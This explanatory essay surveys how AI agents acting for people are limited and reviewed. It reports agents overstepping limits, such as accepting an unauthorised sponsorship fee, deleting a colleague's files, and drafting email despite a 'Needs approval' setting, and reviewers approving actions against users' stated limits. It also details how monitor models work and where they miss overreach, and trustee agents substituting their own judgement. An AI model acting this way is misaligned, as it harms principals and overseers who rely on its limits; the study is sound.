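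The agent could still write "we accept" above that line, but the organisers would have good reason to check before reserving a place. How much legal protection this gives Heyneman is a separate question. People also stop reading standard text. In one example from South and colleagues, a physician's agent that can only read text makes a diagnosis without a specialist's video assessment. It adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, and the physician overlooks the caveat. South and colleagues conclude that the patient portal should have received the agent's limitations in a form its software could act on.

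AP2's model of signed authority lets developers define new kinds of mandate for purposes other than payment, so it could also cover promises. An event's booking system could require a signed sponsorship mandate before recording a sponsor, just as a shop requires a checkout mandate. This protects a principal only if the other party has such a system. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (October 2026) reported that eight companies, including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, were developing an open standard for agents that deal with businesses. But a businessman answering texts on his phone is unlikely to run software that checks credentials.

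The third option is a gate on outgoing messages, which needs no cooperation from the other side. Li and colleagues built one, ConLeash, between the agent and its tools. It reduces every tool call to four features: where the data comes from, where it is going, how sensitive it is and what the call would do. ConLeash allows calls within the boundaries the user has already approved and holds the rest for the user to decide. A user can also set absolute rules, for example that no file from outside a project folder may go to an external recipient. ConLeash translates these into rules that software can check, and blocks violations without asking.

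On 984 recorded task sequences, it let through 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that exceeded the user's permission. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). These are good results for limits on recipients and attachments, but they are little evidence of how well it would limit promises, because an email accepting a 24,000-franc fee and one thanking the organiser for his time can have the same recipient and no attachment.

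Software could look for sums of money in outgoing messages instead, but it would miss an acceptance that names no sum. A cruder rule might work better, which is to hold every message to a counterparty once they have mentioned a price. The software would then only have to recognise a price in an incoming message, not interpret the agent's reply. If the organisers stated the fee in a message, this rule would have held the Davos acceptance whatever its wording, and most of the invitations to coffee would still have gone out. But it would also hold a reply to someone who had only mentioned the price of a train ticket, and it would miss promises that involve no money, such as an agreement to speak at a rival event. Heyneman would also still have had to approve the Davos message himself, so for promises of this kind a limit mainly reduces how often the agent has to ask.

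### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Researchers have proposed many ways to let users set limits on an agent's purchases, messages, use of files and other actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 of these proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, and focuses on permissions that vary from one user to the next. If a company let its agent send passport details only to recognised airlines' websites, the rule would be too strict for someone who books through a small travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants the details shared.

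Michael and Roesner, both at the University of Washington, divide the work of a permission system into three parts:

- Specifying is how the user states the limit. It can be a plain sentence, a choice such as "always", "once" or "never", a structured rule, or even a piece of code.
- Deriving is how the system turns that into the rule it will apply. A model may translate the user's sentence, or guess the rule from the task without asking. A fixed program may do the translation, or the system may use the rule exactly as the user wrote it.
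- Enforcing is how the system detects a violation while the agent works. It may use a second model, code that a model has written, ordinary code, or a question to the user.

AP2 is not among the systems listed, but it fits the scheme. The agent drafts limits from the user's request as structured rules, the user confirms them, and ordinary code enforces them.

Twelve of the 21 proposals take little effort from the user. Eleven express their rules in a formal language with an exact meaning. Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same answer, although three of these do so by asking the user. Michael and Roesner conclude that none of the proposals fully combines all three qualities. The qualities are hard to combine because a rule in plain language is easy to write but usually needs a model to interpret it, and someone has to learn how to write an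 exact, formal rule.

They think a system that combines natural-language rules, formal specifications and deterministic enforcement is achievable. A system called FORGE may already come close, since their lists place it under all three, though their discussion of the gap doesn't mention it. None of the proposals comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which is a serious shortcoming for anyone who, like Shikiar, wants authority to be revocable.

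The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 did better on later changes and worse on almost everything else. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser. Claude Cowork let users grant access to a folder but not take it back within the same session.

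The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and when questioned said it had inferred permission from the prompt. The draft did not commit the user to anything, but the chatbot was supposed to ask first under that setting. Codex had a clearer switch that let a model review actions automatically. It was off by default, but once turned on it applied to every tool in the session. These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date. At the time, users who tired of approving actions often had no alternative but to let another model decide.

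## The case for letting the agent decide and correcting it afterwards

Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley, California, lets agents pay his parking tickets, search for date-night ideas and text his friends, colleagues and local restaurants. He expects the agents to get some things wrong, and says in The Star's article that anyone who has had human employees knows "that they are going to make mistakes, too".

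Supporters of wide discretion argue that if the agent stops for every decision, the principal ends up doing most of the work they had delegated.

### What constant approval costs

Someone who has to approve every text an agent sends to a restaurant could almost as easily write the texts. Requiring approval is a bigger problem for long jobs, because the work stops until someone responds. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished work in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An agent that needed approval at midnight would have to wait until somebody woke up.

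Many errors also take less time to fix than to prevent. Suppose an agent archives 200 emails and gets four wrong. Approving each one at five seconds apiece takes nearly 17 minutes, while restoring the four at 20 seconds apiece takes 80 seconds. More generally, if an agent errs with probability *p*, an error takes time *c* to correct, and a person who checks each action catches a share *q* of the errors, checking saves time only if *p* × *q* × *c* is greater than *a*, the time each check takes. With a 2% error rate and five seconds per check, checking saves time for someone who catches every error only if the average error would take more than 250 seconds to correct. For someone who catches half the errors, the threshold is 500 seconds. The calculation assumes that the user will eventually notice the error and that it can be corrected, which is true of archived email but not of everything.

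Developers who have stopped approving each action mostly talk about being interrupted less. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes Martin Emde, who has started 2,425 sessions since December with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A second model usually approves the agent's actions, and jobs such as compiling daily notes from several work apps run unattended. Anthropic says that at business customers that adopted this arrangement, the people who use it complete about 25% more code changes, though they may have been keener users already.

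Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Supporters also argue that for these users, the realistic alternative to automated review is little or no review. Wild adds that an opinion about AI can be correct in June and wrong by August, so a safeguard designed around last year's error rate may keep interrupting people after errors have become rare.

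The comparison with employees is weaker where other people are involved, because the restaurants and colleagues who receive texts from Wild's agents have not agreed to accept the agents' mistakes, as he has.

### How one model reviews another

An automated reviewer is a second model that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's proposed actions. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, sets out the steps:

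1. Fixed rules sort the actions. Searching and reading files go ahead because they change nothing. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control, a system that keeps earlier versions of files.
2. Everything else, including system commands, web requests and the use of outside services, goes to the reviewer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that the tools returned.
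3. A fast first stage answers only yes or no to blocking. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It compares the action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
5. If the reviewer allows the action, it runs. If not, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach.
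6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the session.

Anthropic doesn't show the reviewer the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also leaves out tool results, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The reviewer became worse at catching overreach when Anthropic tried including the explanations and results.

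More than twenty default rules block actions such as irreversibly destroying data, sending internal data outside and changing shared resources that the agent did not create. The reviewer should also treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, since that job may belong to someone else.

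A reviewer of this design, which does not receive tool results, could have missed the Davos acceptance. If the businessman's message stated the price, it reached the agent as a tool result. If the agent then wrote "Sounds good, put us down for it", the reviewer would have received Heyneman's request for a speaking slot and a friendly reply, with no mention of 24,000 francs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex does receive shortened tool results. That reviewer would have had a better chance of finding the price.

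OpenAI released that reviewer in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions that reach it. That is a good result if nearly all of those actions are legitimate, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer blocked the ones that weren't.

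### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic first measured auto mode on its own employees' work. On 10,000 real tool calls, auto mode's reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged later, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

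The second stage makes the reviewer block fewer harmless actions but miss more overreach. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real overreach, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A user who mainly fears unauthorised commitments might accept that many interruptions, though a programmer running hundreds of commands probably would not.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

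Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks, because overreach is rare. If one action in a thousand were overreach, 10,000 actions would include ten cases. The reviewer would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless actions. Emde's team found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct. After a false alarm, however, the agent usually only has to retry, since it can look for another way to do the job.

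In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans and published newer figures. In a test with planted dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89%, far more than the paid human testers did. Among real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for riskier work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about what it was protecting.

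Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but the published error rates still come from coding.

### When the request leaves out the limits

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests whose purpose was clear but which left the target, the scale or the risk open. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 such requests, for example to cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones. Some of those it let through were project edits that auto mode allows without review. On the 160 actions that the reviewer examined, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues do not think these results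 contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark again in late 2026 on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Claude Code's figure is based on only 24 such actions, because its agent proposed fewer. None of the reviewers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Stronger models did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. A stronger model cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to give verdicts in the second stage, and the program treats a refusal as a block.

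In most cases the reviewers lacked the rule they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request doesn't mention this. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

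Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
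| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original-request figures differ from those in the live runs because the reviewers don't always repeat their decisions. When the agents restarted the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

One sentence therefore helped more than a stronger reviewer. But Yang and colleagues took that sentence from the answer key, whereas a real user has to think of the limits beforehand. Jason Yeh, for example, had not thought to tell his assistant not to book a table. When instructions leave such gaps, agents tend to guess instead of stopping. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

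Even when users had stated limits, the Codex reviewer sometimes recognised that an action lacked permission and approved it anyway. In one run it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and allowed 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. These approvals overrode the users' stated limits, though someone who favours later correction might defend them. The out-of-scope actions in these tests were commands such as deletions and restarts, so the results don't show how often a reviewer would allow an unwanted promise.

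### Undoing, delaying and correcting

The simplest way to make an action reversible is to save the earlier state. Caper, a system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026), takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace before each command. It then runs the command, withholds the result from the agent and gives a reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

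The reviewer can thus judge what a command did instead of guessing from its wording. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. On 682 tasks from a benchmark called SABER, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On another 102 tasks, which Wu and colleagues built to hide the harm inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of these tasks.

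Two designs leave the final judgement to a person. YoloFS collects an agent's file changes in a staging area, and the user reviews them together before they become permanent. GoEx lets actions run, limits the damage they can do and relies on undoing the bad ones. But a snapshot can restore only what is inside the workspace, so Caper switches off outgoing network access, which would leave an agent like Heyneman's unable to send anything.

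Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses Send, so that the user can still cancel it. An agent that works at night would need a much longer delay, perhaps until eight in the morning. Heyneman could then have cancelled the acceptance before it was sent.

If the principal doesn't look at a message, it stays unsent under sign-off but goes out once a delay ends. Sending by default is convenient for a dinner booking but dangerous for a sponsorship if the principal is on a long flight.

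The principal also has to find the errors. Codex keeps transcripts of its sessions, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, users can ask Codex to analyse what happened in them. But a full transcript may contain dozens of tool calls. A short list of everything the agent accepted, ordered or promised, with a link to each message, would make unauthorised commitments easier to find.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they supervise agents. Most set some limits beforehand, watched some work as it happened and reviewed the rest afterwards. The mix depended on the stakes, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. They understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as outputs and file changes, and were less sure how agents handled data out of view. Later review therefore works better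 for a visible mistake than for a disclosure of data that the user doesn't see. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools make clearer which actions a user can reverse.

If an agent has misstated the principal's opinion, the principal can edit the statement where the platform allows it, or send a correction. Either works only if the principal reads what the agent wrote, and works best before anyone has replied. Users of Habermolt, a platform where agents deliberate on their behalf, seldom revised their agents' statements.

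### What nobody can take back

When Anthropic graded harm in its flagged sessions, it gave 0 to a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The scale combines the size of a mistake with how reversible it is, but a small mistake can be permanent. If an agent messages a stranger the user's home address, it has leaked only one line of text, but deleting the message won't make the stranger forget it.

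How easily an action can be undone also depends on time and on other people. An archived email is easy to restore, but if it contained a deadline, restoring it a week later may not help. A restaurant booking can be cancelled for free until the cancellation period ends. Withdrawing a promise does little harm until the other party has relied on it, but Heyneman would have had no way of knowing whether the organisers had already done so.

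Heyneman did try correction afterwards, telling the organisers that he couldn't pay. The published account doesn't show how much of what he then paid to attend he would have paid anyway. The correction may have cost him little money, but the threat to bar him suggests that it lost him some of the organisers' goodwill.

Many supporters of discretion accept an exception for permanent harm. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the AI company AI21 Labs, told Fortune (2026) that agents suit fairly simple, low-stakes work with a high tolerance for error, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight for interesting titbits. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to outsiders, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can also mark particular tools so that Claude Code always asks before using them, according to Anthropic's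 *Choose a permission mode*. An agent's messaging tool would be an obvious candidate, but Wild would then have to approve texts to restaurants again.

### Delegates and trustees

An agent with wide discretion may also have to choose between what its principal asked for and what would be good for them. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight, which leaves at 5 a.m., and they have a dinner the night before that will end at midnight. A good human assistant might book a later flight for $40 more, and the user might thank them for it.

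Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who acts as the people they represent would act, from a trustee, who uses their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, arguing that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. On this view, an agent that only follows its principal's preferences can serve the principal badly, especially when those preferences rest on a mistake.

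Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles in *From Delegates to Trustees* by having language models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. A model wrote a biography for each person, with details such as income and party. Some policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage. Others covered five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions.

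As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve the person, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six consecutive five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores for each option:

*U*(α) = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

The option with the higher total won. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a low value makes the distant future count for little. Suppose a yes vote scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, while a no vote scores 60, 55, 50, 50, 50 and 50. Yes wins by 360 to 315 when α is 1, but no wins by about 111 to 95 when α is 0.5. In a second version, the model gave each option only one short-term and one long-term score.

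Fulay and colleagues tested two models each from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now old. They also asked each model for its own position without giving it a biography. When the trustee gave most weight to the long term, votes generally moved towards expert opinion. For example, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, votes moved towards the model's own position, with agreement rising from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o.

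The shift was largest for people whose politics differed from the model's. On contested policies, votes cast for Republican profiles matched the model's position 19% of the time under the delegate approach and nearly 62% under the trustee approach. For Democrats, agreement fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

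On the five topics where experts agreed, the models' own positions already matched the experts'. The trustee votes may therefore have improved because the models reasoned well about each person's interests, or only because the models replaced the voters' opinions with their own, which happened to be sound. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and because the voters were invented, it also can't show whether either role accurately represented a real person or served anyone's interests.

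The main objection to trustee agents is that they make misrepresentation harder to identify. If a delegate says that its principal supports more immigration, the principal can point out that they never said so. A trustee can reply that the policy would be good for them in the long run, since its statements and commitments may not be based on anything the principal said. A trustee might have refused the Davos sponsorship because Heyneman couldn't afford it, or accepted because the publicity would help his startup. Fulay and colleagues also warn that widespread use of trustee-like systems could give the companies behind the models considerable power over people's decisions, and they want users to be told explicitly about any such role.

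Advocates of trustee agents can fairly reply that following someone's stated preferences can also harm them. An agent that sends its principal's angry resignation letter at midnight, as instructed, may seriously harm the principal. But an agent does not need a trustee's full freedom to prevent this. It could hold the letter until morning and ask again, without writing anything of its own in the principal's name.

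## How accurately a model can speak for one person

Fulay and colleagues had models vote on behalf of invented people, so the votes could not be checked against anyone's real views. With a real person, researchers can ask the person and the model the same question and compare the answers. They have done this with surveys and personality tests, and have also tried models as stand-ins in text chats and recorded meetings. Models are fairly good at giving an answer that a typical person might give, but much worse at giving the answer that a particular person would give.

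### Four ways to put words in someone's mouth

Suppose an agent answers email for a teacher called Priya. A colleague asks whether Priya would support moving the school's parents' evening online, and the agent replies, "Yes, she's in favour." Priya has never told it so. The reply could have come about in several ways:

- The agent has nothing from Priya on the subject, so the model gives the answer that teachers in general tend to give.
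- The agent has an old or incomplete record. Priya praised online meetings in an email two years ago and has since changed her mind, or she has only ever complained about them in person.
- The conversation demands an answer. The colleague wants a yes or no by five o'clock, and the model supplies one instead of leaving the question open.
- The agent's goal rewards a convenient claim. Priya has asked it to get her onto the planning committee, and the colleague who runs the committee likes the idea.

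The colleague would read the same sentence in every case, but the remedies differ. More information about Priya could help an agent that knows too little about her, but it would not stop one that has a reason to say yes anyway.

Researchers have tested the first cause most thoroughly, by comparing the same model with and without a person's data. They have also tested whether incentives lead to false claims, but with agents that work for companies. The studies of incomplete records below vary how much information a model receives about a person, but not how old that information is. Evidence on the pressure to answer is indirect and comes mainly from meetings.

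### What 88% of a person's own consistency means

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States, asking each person 500 questions on subjects such as personality, money and reasoning. They gave a model most of each person's answers to create a "digital twin", then asked it to predict the rest, which came from 16 well-known experiments on human judgement and a study of prices. The participants answered those remaining questions again at least two weeks or so later.

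On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 for matching the person and 0 otherwise. On a numerical scale, the score depends on the distance between the two answers:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| ÷ range of the scale

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

The twins' average accuracy was 71.72%. People's own second answers, scored against their first in the same way, were 81.72% accurate. Toubia and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report that the twins achieved 87.67% of people's own consistency. The comparison is reasonable because people sometimes tick the wrong box or change their minds, and no model could be expected to predict that perfectly.

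But the ratio makes the twins look better than they are, because random guessing, which scored 59.17%, already reaches about 72% of people's own consistency. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and people's own consistency is 100, the twins score about 56.

If people's answers change as much within a few weeks as they did in the retest, an agent that relies on old records will sometimes state something its principal would no longer say, even when it quotes the records correctly.

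Some of the twins' errors were large and ran in one direction. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that itself kills 5%. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine but only 4% of the twins did, so at least nine in ten participants who refused had a twin that accepted. On another question, about 45% of participants supported more deportations while 74.1% of twins opposed them, so at least four in ten supporters had a twin that took the opposite side. An agent that made errors like these in a political discussion would state the opposite of its principal's position, however accurate it was on average.

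### How a high score can hide little knowledge of the person

Many of the same researchers then ran a harder test of the twins, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the original participants to take part in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Much of the material was new, which matters because a model may reproduce the published result of a famous experiment if it was described in its training data.

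They also varied what information the model received about each person. One version had the full set of more than 500 answers, another had only 14 demographic facts such as age, income and political party, and a third had nothing.

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Full personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
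| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, a twin with full data would miss by about 1.5 points on average, and a model given no information about the person would miss by about 1.6. The model without personal information achieved nearly 90% of the twin's improvement over random answers. The difference between full data and demographics alone was small enough to be due to chance.

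A model can score well without any information about the individual, because most people's answers to a given question are fairly close together. Suppose a third of people answer 3 on a seven-point scale, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5. A model that answers 4 for everyone is off by two-thirds of a point on average, for an accuracy of 0.89, but it cannot distinguish between any two of these people.

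Correlation detects that failure by measuring, for each question, whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. Full personal data did help here, raising the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But 0.197 is still low, and Peng and colleagues compare it with the correlation between height and intelligence.

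A twin can also rank people correctly and still misstate what each of them thinks. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both. With full data it might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each answer is still off by one point. A market researcher may only need the order, but Priya's colleague wants to know what Priya herself thinks.

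The twins' answers differed from those of the people they represented by an average of 0.252, where 1 is the full scale. They were closer to the answers of the model without any personal data (0.175) and closest to the demographics-only answers (0.132). The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is good evidence that models fill gaps with what people in general say, or what people of a certain age, income and party say, even when they have hundreds of the person's own answers.

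The errors would not cancel out across many users either. Twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they modelled, found targeted advertising less intrusive and trusted other people more. They also tended to answer factual questions correctly when those people got them wrong. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. An agent with the same tendencies would make its principal seem better informed and more agreeable than they are, and the principal may not object until someone relies on that impression.

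Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best overall results with the older GPT-4.1, where the correlation rose to 0.232 at one setting. Developers have since released stronger models, which may make better use of a person's data, but no model can look up an opinion the person has never expressed.

These surveys may be harder than an agent's usual work. The twins had to answer questions on new subjects from the person's earlier answers on other subjects, whereas an assistant replying to a client can often find last week's email on the same matter. The results therefore apply best to an agent that has no such record and has to guess.

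### Learning a person from their own writing

Few people will spend two and a half hours on a survey so that an agent can represent them better, but most have years of messages and posts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text helps a model answer as a particular person would. They gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They then compared these scores with the person's own and with those the same models produced without any posts.

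The posts did not consistently help. When GPT-4 answered one question at a time, they reduced its average error on openness to experience from 0.58 to 0.50 on a five-point scale. Gemma, a much smaller model, did about as well without the posts (0.47) as with them (0.49). The posts cut Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once, but such large gains were uncommon.

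The models' errors also varied between people, which the averages don't show. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. In general, the models were most accurate for people near the middle and rated unusual people as closer to the average than they were. An agent may therefore represent someone with ordinary views well, but make generic statements on behalf of someone with an unusual outlook, who has more to lose from them.

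More text did not reliably reduce the error either. The instructions allowed the models to answer "NA" if a person's text was too short or uninformative, but the answers still often tended towards the average, so permission to leave a question blank is not enough to prevent guessing. GPT-4 and the three small open models in this study are far behind current ones, and answering a personality questionnaire is quite different from writing a business email. The study's most useful lesson for people who test agents is to run the model without the personal data as well, because if the score barely changes, the data add little to its accuracy.

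### Sounding like someone

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used far more material to try to imitate a single person. Their system drew on 434,085 messages from the lead author's conversations between 2013 and 2024, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, it retrieved 50 relevant extracts from the messages and passed them to Gemini 1.5 Pro with the other material.

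The author's friends then chatted with two participants whose names they couldn't see, and had to pick out the author. They picked the system in seven of the ten rounds that paired it with another friend pretending to be the author, and picked the author himself in 13 of the 20 rounds that paired him with the system. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. When asked afterwards, only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

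The system's facts and opinions were less convincing than its style. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, it seldom fabricated anything, but it also rarely used the true biographical details it had. The author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been for a bachelor party, and the friend recognised him from this. The system had seen the same exchange but did not respond to it. Another friend called the participants incompetent and became suspicious of one who didn't object, because the author would have.

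The low rate of fabrication may be partly due to the instructions, which told the model to stay on topic and avoid facts it could not verify. The topics also helped, since the players discussed how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred questions that only the author could answer. An agent may face such questions, for example when a client asks whether the agent's principal ever received the contract.

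Style matters here mainly because it affects whether anyone notices an error. In an earlier round of the experiment, with no AI, people tried to tell a friend from another friend imitating them. They succeeded in 17 of 30 games, also no better than chance. If close friends struggle to do this, a businessman in Switzerland who has never met the principal is unlikely to notice a sentence the principal would not have written.

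Agents increasingly have access to people's messages. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. They also cite research in which retrieving a person's past messages reproduced that person's opinions better than further training on the messages did, while the training better reproduced their everyday style. A developer who wants fewer false statements should therefore prioritise retrieval, even if the result sounds less like the user.

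### Habermolt: opinions stated while the user is away

On Habermolt, a public website, agents state opinions for real users in discussions of policy and other questions. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, who built the platform, report on 140 discussions, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. An agent usually takes part as follows:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views in a free-text memory, which it uses in every discussion.
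2. At intervals the user has chosen, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient.
3. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements that others have proposed as a group position, and may propose one of its own. The user need not know that the discussion exists.
4. The platform combines all the rankings to choose a winning statement, and does so again whenever something changes.

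Alternatively, the user can send the agent to a particular discussion, and the agent then interviews them about that topic before writing anything.

When somebody proposes a new statement, the platform itself inserts it in the middle of the ranking of every agent already in the discussion. Low and colleagues regard the middle as an unbiased starting point, but until the agent next reviews the list, the user's ranking includes a view on a statement that neither the user nor the agent has considered.

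Low and colleagues examined whether agents that work from memory represent their users as well as agents that interview them on the topic. They converted each opinion in a discussion into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how alike each pair was using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their users.

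Users can also bring agents they run themselves, which may use other models and longer profiles. Those agents' opinions were just as alike, at 0.747. If anything, agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions, perhaps because users who supply a lot of information resemble one another.

All this is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation. Agents should write similar opinions for users who agree with one another, and varied opinions could all be wrong. The comparison also rests on just 33 opinions that followed an interview, against 766 written from memory, and the people interviewed may already have had stronger or more unusual views. A direct test would be to ask users whether they agree with the opinions written for them. But the pattern is what one would expect if Habermolt's agents, like the digital twins, fall back on the model's usual answer.

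Habermolt users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. Because they are absent when it writes, Habermolt sends each user a weekly email asking them to review one of the agent's recent actions. A model scores the unreviewed actions for the risk of misrepresentation, and the email leads with the riskiest and links to a page where the user can correct it. But the model checks each action against the agent's stored memory, so an opinion that faithfully repeats an outdated memory will score as low risk.

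Of the 91 users whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one, so very few opinions had been corrected by the people they described. Some of the other 83 users may have read their agents' opinions and been content with them, and some may never have looked. The figure therefore doesn't show that most opinions were accurate or that most users missed errors.

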